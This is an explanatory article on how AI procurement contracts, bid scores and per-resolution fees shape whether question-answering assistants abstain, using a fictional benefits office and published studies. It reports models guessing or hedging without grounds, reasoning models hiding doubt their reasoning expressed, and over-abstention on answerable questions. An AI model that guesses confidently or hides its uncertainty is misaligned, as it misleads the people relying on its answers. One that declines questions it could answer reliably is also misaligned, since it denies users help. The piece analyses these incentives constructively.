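# How AI procurement contracts can specify and protect abstention behaviour

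## What is abstention, and where does a contract touch it?

An AI system abstains when it declines to answer a question, or passes the case to a person, because it lacks sufficient grounds to answer. Government agencies, hospitals and companies now buy question-answering systems that run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. These models can fluently answer almost any question, including questions they have no basis for answering. How often they answer without a basis depends partly on engineering and partly on procurement, the process by which an organisation chooses, contracts for and pays for a product.

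A county benefits office might buy an AI assistant to answer caseworkers' questions from its rulebook on food assistance. The assistant searches the rulebook for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One client rents out her driveway to commuters for $80 a month, and her caseworker asks whether that money counts as income. The rulebook covers wages, pensions and rent from lodgers, but it doesn't mention driveways. In this example, the state agency responsible for the rules would say the money counts if asked.

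This office is fictional, but similar assistants exist. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes one that draws only on vetted sources and responds "I don't know the answer", or gives a link, when a question is outside its scope. Code for America, a US nonprofit, is working with the AI developer Anthropic on a similar tool for caseworkers who handle SNAP, the federal food benefit.

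### What the caseworker might see

The assistant might reply that the driveway money counts. That answer is correct, but the rulebook has no such rule, so the answer came from the model's training and the caseworker has no page to check it against. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls any answer without support in the system's documents a grounding violation, whether or not it is correct. The answer is also a guess, because it was given without sufficient grounds. The assistant could just as fluently have replied that driveway rent is exempt, and the client might then have received benefits that she later had to repay.

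A hedged answer admits the gap but fills it anyway, as in "the rulebook does not mention driveways, but the money probably counts." *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls this partial abstention. A busy caseworker can take the second half of that sentence and drop the first. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026), which covers the UK government's chatbot, takes a more careful approach. Where official guidance is thin, it prefers a partial response that acknowledges the limitation, or no response, to a misleading one. In the driveway case, a partial response of this kind would show the rule on lodgers, note that it does not mention driveways, and stop there.

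The simplest way for an assistant to abstain is to say "I don't know." It also abstains when it hands the question off to the office's policy unit, which takes somebody's time but may get the client a reliable answer.

The last possibility is a policy refusal, in which the assistant declines because a vendor or buyer rule forbids the request, regardless of what information the system has. It might reply that it may not advise on individual cases. To the caseworker, this can look much like "I don't know", and researchers often use one word for both. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of safety or values. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates the two. The narrower usage is better for a contract because abstentions and policy refusals require different fixes. Adding a page on driveways to the office's rulebook should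 resolve the abstention, but the policy refusal will remain until someone changes the policy.

Hedges are the hardest responses to classify when counting abstentions. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared question-answering systems over 245 Korean policy reports and sorted every response as a clean refusal, a hedge or an answer. Their own multi-stage system tended to hedge on questions that were unanswerable from the reports. A plain RAG system refused those questions, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. Only 10 of the 100 test questions were unanswerable, so the comparison on those questions is limited. Still, with only two categories, they would have had to count the hedges as either refusals or answers, and that choice would have changed the multi-stage system's results.

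### Counting both kinds of failure

Three measures describe this behaviour. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For $N$ questions with $C$ right answers and $E$ wrong ones, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write coverage as $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk as $E/(C+E)$. Over-abstention is declining cases that the system could have answered reliably, and its simplest measure is the share of answerable questions that the system declined.

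Suppose the benefits office tests three assistants on 100 questions. The rulebook contains answers to 80 of them but not the other 20, and the office counts any answer to those 20 as wrong.

| Assistant | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined, rulebook has the answer | Declined, rulebook has no answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 24% | 0% |
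| B | 39 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 2.5% | 50% |
| C | 73 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 78% | 6.4% | 5% |

Assistant A answers every question, including the 20 it should have abstained on. Assistant B has the lowest selective risk, but caseworkers using it have to look up half of the answers in the rulebook by hand. Assistant C is probably the one to buy, although it doesn't come first on any of the three measures.

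Over-abstention can be counted in two ways. B may have declined some of those 40 questions because it would have got them wrong, and in that case declining was sensible. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) therefore counts an abstention as needless only if the same model answered that question correctly in a reference run. This method is fairer to the vendor but takes more work, because the tester first has to find out which questions the system can answer. A contract can use either method but has to specify which.

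If a contract measures only one of the two failures, the vendor can reduce it by allowing more of the other. A system that refuses every question gives no wrong answers. Terven and colleagues came close to this in experiments with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. They required a confidence filter to release only answers with an estimated chance of being right above 85%. The filter released two answers to 2,000 trivia questions. Both were correct, so its selective risk was zero, and it would have met a contract that only capped wrong answers. A second filter, which they had trained for the task, answered about 21% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong. It scored better on their overall measure, even though that measure penalises mistakes heavily.

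The trade-off between the two failures is not fixed, either. The trained filter raised coverage, averaged over two confidence settings, from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered pooled selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. A buyer can therefore reasonably ask for improvement on both.

Several general-purpose chatbots showed the opposite failure when the Open Data Institute, a UK research organisation, asked them about government services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, they rarely admitted to not having an answer and attempted every query, even when their responses were incomplete or wrong. Because they attempted every query, they would have received a full score on a test that measured only coverage.

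Accuracy among the answers given, a figure vendors like to quote, can hide differences in how often products abstain. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products and found that this accuracy ranged only from 97.0% to 98.0%, while the share of questions declined ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. (They work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product was one of the three and did not come first on their overall score.) *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that an abstention is neither correct nor incorrect, so any single score over all questions depends on the value assigned to abstentions, and a score over only the answered questions leaves out the lost coverage.

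Over-abstention also harms people, though the harm is easier to overlook than a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers and estimated that seeing a chatbot's responses raised their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest client questions. An over-cautious assistant would presumably decline many of those questions.

### The stages of a purchase

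A purchase begins with a solicitation, the document in which the office describes what it wants and invites bids. Asking for an assistant that "answers all staff questions" discourages abstention. The office can encourage it instead by asking vendors to explain what their system does when the rulebook has no answer. US federal agencies can base such a request on the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on buying language models. The memo's list of extra details an agency may seek includes the instructions that shape how a model responds to incomplete or contradictory information.

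The next stage is bid scoring, in which the office awards points to the competing offers. If the points depend on the share of questions answered correctly, a blank scores the same as a mistake, and the vendor whose system guesses most will tend to win. Deducting points for wrong answers makes a blank score higher than a mistake, which reduces the advantage of guessing.

The contract's statement of work sets out what the vendor must deliver. It can list "I don't know" and a hand-off as correct outputs when the rulebook has no relevant rule. Otherwise, the vendor may have to argue later that declining counted as doing the job. The Government Digital Service developed GOV.UK Chat itself, so its quality criteria are not contract terms, but the "relevance and answer rate" criterion could easily be used in a contract. It requires responses to address the query and handle out-of-scope questions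 correctly.

Before paying, the office runs an acceptance test, which the system must pass before the office is obliged to accept it. The choice of questions matters more than the pass mark. If the rulebook answers every test question, abstaining can only lower the score, and a system that never abstains will pass easily. The test therefore has to include the driveway question, or twenty like it.

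Once the assistant is in use, service levels set measured standards that the vendor must meet throughout the contract. A target of resolving 90% of questions without a human counts every hand-off against the vendor, including the right ones. Setting a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage allows abstention but limits it. Payment terms affect abstention more directly. If the office pays per resolved question, each hand-off costs the vendor money. A flat fee removes that loss but does not reward the vendor for abstaining well.

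Language models often change during a contract. A change notice is the vendor's warning that it is about to replace or alter the model. The new model may abstain far more or far less than the one that passed the acceptance test, so the notice protects abstention only if the office can test the new model before the switch. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Law Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy a new US federal clause that combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer.

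The office can claim remedies when the vendor fails to meet the contract's requirements. The mildest is usually a service credit, which reduces the fee when the vendor misses a service level, and the most severe is ending the contract. If remedies apply only to unanswered questions, the vendor has an incentive to make the system guess, while remedies for wrong answers encourage abstention. A requirement also needs enough legal weight to trigger a remedy. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to label its own requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

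### Who controls the behaviour

All these terms bind the company that signs the contract. For the benefits office, that company may well be a reseller or an integrator. A reseller sells access to another firm's product, while an integrator combines a model with the rulebook, a search engine and a screen for caseworkers. The model developer, the company that trained the model, may have no contract with the office. The Office of Management and Budget describes such indirect purchases as common in federal procurement. Even GOV.UK Chat, which a government team develops in-house, runs on Anthropic's models and Amazon's cloud.

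Much of the assistant's tendency to answer or decline comes from the developer's training, which the integrator did not carry out and often cannot inspect. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar hierarchy for written instructions, in which the developer's standing instructions to the model take precedence over those of the deployer (the firm that builds the application), and the deployer's take precedence over the user's. An integrator can instruct the model to decline when the rulebook has no rule, but that instruction works within the limits the developer has already set. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that each firm in such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages.

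The integrator can still influence abstention without changing the model. The Government Digital Service designed GOV.UK Chat to sort questions before the model answers them and check the responses afterwards. Terven and colleagues tested a trained filter that also leaves the answering model unchanged and selects which answers to release. But when they trained and calibrated the filter on one set of trivia questions and moved it to another, it scored worse, by their measure, than never answering. An integrator who promises good abstention on a county rulebook would have to tune and test on questions about that rulebook.

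If the fault is in the model itself, the company that signed the contract may be unable to fix the behaviour it promised. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's commentary, gives the example of a contractor whose only agreement with the AI provider is a non-negotiable click-through contract. The Office of Management and Budget also acknowledges that when an agency buys through a third party, the information and fixes it can get depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

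The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has tried two ways of dealing with this. Its first draft clause on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined the contractor as the party to the direct contract and made it answerable for every AI provider in the supply chain, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The June revision split the chain into four roles, each with its own duties: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator and the service provider. GSA issued the clause for use in new contracts at the start of October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), with an effective date of October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition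 rules*).

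## Why do buyers end up paying vendors to hide uncertainty?

If the benefits office had ranked its three assistants on accuracy alone, it would have bought A, with 76 right answers and 24 wrong, instead of C, with 73 right and 5 wrong. That ranking scores both a mistake and "I don't know" as zero, so an assistant can raise its score by guessing when it is unsure.

### Accuracy scores reward guessing

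*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens on every test with such a rule. If a system's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, scores higher on average than a blank. The proof doesn't depend on how the system works, so it covers RAG systems too. When the search finds no relevant passage, an accuracy score still favours an invented answer over abstaining.

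Buyers can end up rewarding vendors for hiding uncertainty without anyone intending it. Developers use benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, to choose training methods and to decide which version of a model to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so developers tend to keep versions that guess. A buyer who ranks bids on accuracy adds another test that gives no credit for abstaining, and uses it to award a contract.

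Models also start out inclined to guess. A model is first trained to imitate a huge body of text. It rarely gets facts wrong if they recur often in that text, such as national capitals, but other facts appear only once, like a birthday in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that after this first stage, a model's rate of false answers about arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A county's treatment of driveway rent is plausibly a fact of this sort. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the developer then loses points on most benchmarks.

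*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, shows this loss in a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so an accuracy ranking puts the older model first. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for the newer model, which abstained on about half.

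In April 2026, the same four authors published a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It examines what happens to a developer who tries to reduce wrong answers. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed.

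| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

(The last two columns are points per 100 questions.) The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models but raised all four scores when each wrong answer was penalised by one point. A vendor bidding with Grok 4 would have lost 13 percentage points of accuracy by installing it, possibly enough to lose the contract. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question so that the model can take it into account. The size of the penalty should depend on how much a mistake harms the buyer.

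### Fees per resolved conversation

After the contract is signed, the fee replaces the bid score as the vendor's incentive to hide uncertainty. Customer-service AI offers the best public evidence of this because many vendors publish their prices and define what they charge for.

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers by chat and email. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, according to Sher in the company's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A resolution occurs when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves frustrated with the answer therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. When a buyer runs Fin inside another company's helpdesk software, a customer counts as having left after 24 hours of silence following the last answer, according to Fin's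 pricing page.

Intercom charges nothing when its chatbot, Fin, replies that it has no answer and a member of staff steps in, even if Fin was right not to answer. It also charges nothing when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. But it charges 99 cents for a wrong answer that the customer believes.

Intercom does cancel the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. This protects the buyer's money but does less to encourage abstention. At Intercom's price, assistant A would bill $99 for the benefits office's 100 questions if nobody complained, and C would bill $77.22. If everyone who got a wrong answer came back, A would still bill more, at $75.24 to C's $72.27. With the charge cancelled, a wrong answer earns the vendor nothing, the same as an abstention, so the fee rewards guessing just as an accuracy score does. Guessing stops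 being profitable only when a wrong answer costs the vendor more than its fee.

Other vendors differ mainly in how they treat a customer's silence. SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, bills for a conversation if the customer says nothing for 24 hours after the agent's last reply, and doesn't bill for hand-offs. HubSpot moved to $0.50 per resolved conversation in April 2026. *HubSpot Breeze AI Pricing Explained*, a blog post by another vendor, My AskAI, quotes HubSpot's definition of a resolved conversation as one where the agent provided support and nobody handed the conversation to a human for 72 hours. Zendesk also waits 72 hours, but then has a language model read the conversation and label it "verified" if the agent solved the problem and "contained" if not. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* likewise requires a complete answer and a language model's verdict, and it excludes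 conversations in which the agent says it cannot help.

Having a model check the transcript is better than counting silence as success. The check should catch answers that miss the question, but it probably won't catch a fluent but false answer unless the model also has the documents the answer should be based on.

The definition in the contract matters more than the sales description. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Intercom's payments provider, reports that users pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Intercom's terms are looser. On its own platform, Intercom even bills for some conversations in which the customer asked for a person, if Fin is set to collect details first and the customer stops replying before giving them.

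Buyers have a fair reason to pay per resolution, since it moves some of the risk of a useless agent to the vendor. According to My AskAI, HubSpot previously charged $1 per conversation whether or not the agent resolved it. That price gave HubSpot no direct reason to make the agent useful.

Intercom's terms also include a charge for some hand-offs. If the buyer writes a procedure (a set of steps for Fin to follow) that ends by passing the customer to staff, Intercom charges $0.99, the same as for a resolution. It charges nothing if the buyer puts the hand-off rule in the general settings instead. So a vendor can already earn as much from handing off a case as from resolving it, but only if the buyer foresaw the case and wrote a procedure for it.

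### Targets, caps and satisfaction scores

Buyers can create the same pressure without paying per resolution if they set a containment target, which is the share of cases that the system must keep away from human staff. In the office's test, the rulebook contained answers to only 80 of the 100 questions. To meet a 90% target on those questions, an assistant would have to answer at least ten without any grounds for its answers. Improving the model would not change that, so the buyer would have to expand the rulebook or lower the target.

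A cap on refusals can also encourage guessing. If the contract lets the vendor decline at most 5% of questions, the assistant must answer at least 15 of the 20 that the rulebook doesn't cover. A buyer may well want such a cap to stop a vendor from refusing legitimate requests on policy grounds. But unless the contract counts policy refusals and abstentions separately, the vendor can meet the cap by guessing more.

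Vendors disagree about these measures. Zendesk complains in its marketing that many companies charge for deflection, meaning conversations that end without a solution. Zendesk's own measure, resolution rate, still influences which model its customers get. According to an OpenAI customer story, Zendesk compares models before release and then tracks them in use by resolution rate, among other figures such as response time. A number that vendors charge for can therefore end up guiding the choice of model, although this doesn't show that Zendesk's agents guess more than they should.

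Customers usually give satisfaction scores at the end of a conversation, when they know whether they got an answer but often not whether it was right. A customer in a hurry might well rate "I don't know" below an answer containing a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point out that WildBench, the one benchmark of the ten that gives some credit for uncertainty, may do the same. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

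### Paying for only part of the job

Economists have a general model of this problem. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), considers a worker whose tasks compete for attention and whose employer can measure only some of them. Tying pay closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores has reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't cover them.

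The model also gives a rule for how strong the pay should be. With two tasks, only one of them measured, and a vendor that doesn't mind risk, the best payment per unit of measured work comes out as

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

where $B_1$ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured work, $B_2$ is the value of one unit of unmeasured work, and $d$ is how much unmeasured work the vendor drops for each extra unit of measured work. Say a resolved question saves the benefits office $3 of staff time. Say also that every five extra resolutions bring one bad answer that the assistant should have withheld, at a cost of $10. The best fee is then $3 − $10/5, or $1 per resolution. If the bad answer comes with every three extra resolutions, the result falls below zero, and the office should pay a flat fee. Holmström and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed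 wages even where they could measure part of the work.

Software vendors fit this model only partly. A teacher who shifts time from one subject to another has to teach differently, but a vendor can make its system answer more often with almost no work, by lowering the confidence threshold. This setting is the minimum estimated probability of being right at which the system will answer. Answering and abstaining also compete completely, because with the same model and documents, every extra answer is one fewer abstention. A fee per resolution may therefore distort a vendor's choices faster than it would a teacher's.

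Engineering work, by contrast, can raise coverage and lower selective risk together, through better search or a better filter like the one Terven and colleagues trained. In the model, $d$ is then zero or negative, and paying well for correct answers helps with both tasks. A sensible buyer would want to reward this work without also rewarding the lower threshold.

Vendors also care about their reputation and about renewing the contract, and both can reward them later for doing the unmeasured task well. This is probably why Intercom cancels charges when customers return and why Zendesk checks transcripts. But this incentive works only for mistakes that the buyer discovers and traces to the system. A customer who leaves believing a false answer looks the same in the vendor's records as one who leaves satisfied. The client with the driveway might learn a year later that she must repay part of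 her benefits, and by then her caseworker may not remember where the answer came from. Renewal therefore gives vendors a good reason to avoid obvious failures but a weaker one to avoid the plausible errors that abstention is meant to prevent.

### What models do by default

Incentives would matter less if the underlying models abstained well without being asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this, evaluated 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions include ones that have false premises, concern events after the model's training, or lack a necessary detail. One asks how much of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram to give a dog, without giving the dog's weight.

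Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Caveats and partial answers counted as abstentions, so the test was more lenient than many contracts should be.

Even so, results ranged from near perfect on one dataset to near zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly helped, and versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well on average.

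Kirichenko and colleagues' most surprising finding was that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two models did worse even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects of their training, and they often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

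Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training is the cause. Developers often train reasoning on problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which means that training itself scores accuracy. In a separate model family whose intermediate versions are public, abstention fell after this stage of training. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, the models already have part of the ability that buyers want, and training has discouraged its use.

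The 24% figure comes from two fairly small models from early 2025 and shouldn't be generalised to every reasoning model sold today. Newer results vary widely, even for a single model. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues ran it without special instructions. But in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), it answered 97% of questions from PopQA, a set that emphasises obscure facts, and got 53% of those answers wrong. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 99.9% and got 44% wrong. The two studies used different questions and prompts, which is another reason for the benefits office to test models on its own rulebook.

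### Whether vendors can change it

A contract can only ask for behaviour that a vendor is able to produce, and the easiest way to change how often a model abstains is to change its instructions. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, its share of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Much of GPT-5 mini's apparent weakness on the accuracy ranking had come from abstaining.

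Instructions can also make a model abstain more, and their wording matters a great deal. Zong and colleagues first told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stopped answering almost entirely. They then tried their own method, I-CALM, which asks the model to state its confidence, lists some principles of truthful communication and announces a payoff for each outcome. In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. The points existed only in the prompt and were not used to retrain the model.

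To check whether the abstentions were good ones, Zong and colleagues made the model guess on each question it had declined. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right. Under the plain instruction to admit uncertainty, it gave only 47% of the right ones. The announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of the three ingredients. For this model, though, ranking the answers by its stated confidence and releasing only the top ones was simpler and did slightly better at the same coverage.

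Integrators can use either approach, because neither needs access to the model's internals. But instructions give only imprecise control over abstention. When Kalai and colleagues announced heavier penalties, of 3 or 9 points per error, all four leading models abstained more but still made so many mistakes that they scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. In the latest experiments by Terven and colleagues, raising the required confidence in the prompt from 65% to 85% lowered the share of trivia questions that their trained models answered by only about two percentage points.

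Training can go further, although the evidence is mixed. In an earlier phase of the same project, Terven and colleagues trained each of three open models with two different rewards. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention, while the other also penalised mistakes. They then graded every model with a score that penalised errors and gave zero for abstaining. The models trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons, covering three models and two question sets. On trivia, the largest model averaged about 0.03 when trained with penalties and −0.13 when trained without them, which is worse than a system that never answers. On the second question set, even the models trained with penalties scored below zero. Later attempts to refine the reward produced no consistent gain.

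*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested a different approach on a small 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked the model every training question five times and recorded how often it was right. When it got a question wrong all five times, they trained it to add a marker meaning "I don't know" after its answer. On three sets of general, medical and science questions, the trained model was at most two percentage points less accurate than one with ordinary training. When it added the marker, its answer was wrong between 78% and 92% of the time, depending on the subject. It also added the marker to 4% of its correct answers in science and up to 22% in medicine.

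The model prints its guess next to the uncertainty marker, so its output is a hedge rather than an abstention unless the vendor hides flagged answers. Whoever runs the model can also suppress the marker, and the model then answers every question as an ordinary model would. A vendor whose fee depends on resolved conversations would have a financial reason to suppress it.

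## How should a contract value a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer?

A bid score or fee will reward guessing unless the buyer puts a value on all three outcomes. The simplest way is to count a right answer as 1 and value the others relative to it. A wrong answer then counts as $-k$, where $k$ is the error penalty, and an abstention counts as $-c$, where $c$ is mostly the cost of staff time.

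### The threshold formula

Suppose the assistant's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering gains 1 with probability $p$ and loses $k$ with probability $1-p$, so on average it is worth

$$p - k(1-p) = (k+1)p - k.$$

Abstaining is worth $-c$. Answering is at least as good when $(k+1)p - k \ge -c$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{k-c}{k+1}.$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. With $k=4$ and $c=0$, it is 80%. A penalty of 0.5 for each abstention lowers it to 70%. If an abstention is penalised as heavily as a mistake, the threshold is zero and the system should answer everything.

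The rule dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow's scale gives a mistake a penalty of 1 and a right answer a penalty of 0. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that a system with a penalty of 0.2 for declining should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8, which is the same 80% threshold despite the different scale.

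A contract can also reward abstentions instead of penalising mistakes. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of 3 per error creates the same incentive as 75% credit for abstaining, and they find the credit easier to explain. (Anyone copying penalties from their 2025 paper should check them against the formula, because it pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 where the correct figure is 3.)

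A buyer who uses a standard measure also chooses a threshold, perhaps without noticing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate, the share of questions answered wrongly, scores it the same as a right one. Accuracy therefore implies a threshold of 0%, and the hallucination rate implies a threshold of 100%, at which no uncertain answer is worth giving. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy gives a measure that implies a threshold of 50%.

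### Estimating the two costs

In the benefits office, a right answer saves $3 of staff time. The average cost of a wrong answer is easier to estimate from cases than to guess directly. Suppose caseworkers catch nine in ten wrong answers after wasting $4 of time on each, and the tenth leads to an overpayment that costs $64 to correct. A wrong answer then costs $10 on average, so $k$ is about 3.3 and the threshold is 77% if abstentions cost nothing.

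Most of that $10 comes from the one error that nobody caught, so the estimate depends heavily on how often staff miss mistakes. The office also has to decide whether to count the client's losses. If a client has to repay benefits she has already spent, that cost never appears in the office's budget, and leaving it out would lower the threshold.

It is easy to overstate the cost of abstaining by counting the lost saving twice. If the assistant declines and the caseworker spends $3 of time searching the rulebook, the office has lost only the saving it hoped for. The formula already accounts for that loss, because an abstention doesn't earn the 1 point for a right answer. Only additional costs belong in $c$, such as the time spent reading the refusal. If a hand-off to the policy unit costs $1.50 more than the caseworker's own $3 search, $c$ is 0.5 and the office's threshold falls from 77% to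 65%.

Both costs vary by type of question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an invented meaning for an acronym, which does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. The formula can handle this, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining differs from case to case. The benefits office might use three classes, with made-up values here:

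| Type of question | $k$ | $c$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which form does the client need? | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Does this income count? | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| When is the deadline for an appeal? | 19 | 1 | 90% |

More classes would fit the harms better, but somebody has to sort every test question into one.

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that basing penalties on real harm is impractical for general benchmarks, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This objection is weaker in procurement, since a buyer has one application and knows its users. Kalai and colleagues also argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the instructions state it. Several national exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

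The solicitation should therefore publish $k$ and $c$. In the *Nature* experiments, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn half credit, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty. This raised Grok 4's score, counted as right minus wrong answers, from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. But caseworkers won't state a scoring rule with each question, so the test questions should leave it out too. The vendor can build the threshold into the product instead. Do Rosario and colleagues tested products without mentioning the penalty, to measure how often each product abstained as sold.

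### Comparing two bids

Suppose two vendors each run their system on the same 10,000 questions. Each system's score is the number of right answers, minus $k$ for each wrong answer and $c$ for each abstention.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Selective risk | Score at $k=4$, $c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 9,200 | 800 | 0 | 92% | 8% | 6,000 |
| Vendor B | 8,245 | 255 | 1,500 | 82% | 3% | 7,225 |

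A scores much higher on accuracy, but B comes out ahead when the penalty for each mistake, $k$, is 4. If abstentions carry no penalty, the two tie at a $k$ of about 1.75. If $k$ is 4, they tie when the penalty for each abstention is about 0.82.

Both figures follow from the threshold formula. A gave 1,500 more answers than B, with 955 more right and 545 more wrong, so its extra answers were in effect right 63.7% of the time. They are worth having only if the threshold is below 63.7%, which requires a $k$ under 1.75 or, at $k=4$, a $c$ over 0.82. At the benefits office's estimate of $k=3.3$, B is the better bid if an abstention costs less than about $1.72 in extra staff time.

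Penalties have also changed the ranking of real products. Do Rosario and colleagues ranked Google's Gemini product first on accuracy, at 96.8%, and OpenAI's second, at 94.8%. With a penalty of 4, OpenAI's product led by 0.86 points per question to 0.79, and it stayed first at every penalty from 1 to 9. A buyer with results like these wouldn't need a precise value for $k$. But the lead at $k=4$ narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so it would be weak grounds for awarding a contract.

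### Coverage floors and risk ceilings

Vendor B scored higher, but A may have the better system with its threshold set too low. A risk-coverage curve can show which system is better. The tester records the system's confidence in each answer and raises the threshold in steps from 0 to 1. At each step, the system withholds answers with confidence below the threshold, and the tester plots the coverage and selective risk of the rest. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes this procedure.

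A fair comparison measures both systems' selective risk at the same coverage. Suppose A withheld its 1,500 least certain answers and only 170 of the remaining 8,500 were wrong. Its selective risk would be 2%, compared with B's 3%, and the office should buy A and ask for a different setting. Researchers often summarise the whole risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. That area includes coverage levels at which the buyer would never run the system, so the curve near the intended level is more useful.

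The curve also shows which setting suits the buyer. Terven and colleagues give an identity that, on the scale used here and with $c=0$, makes the score per question

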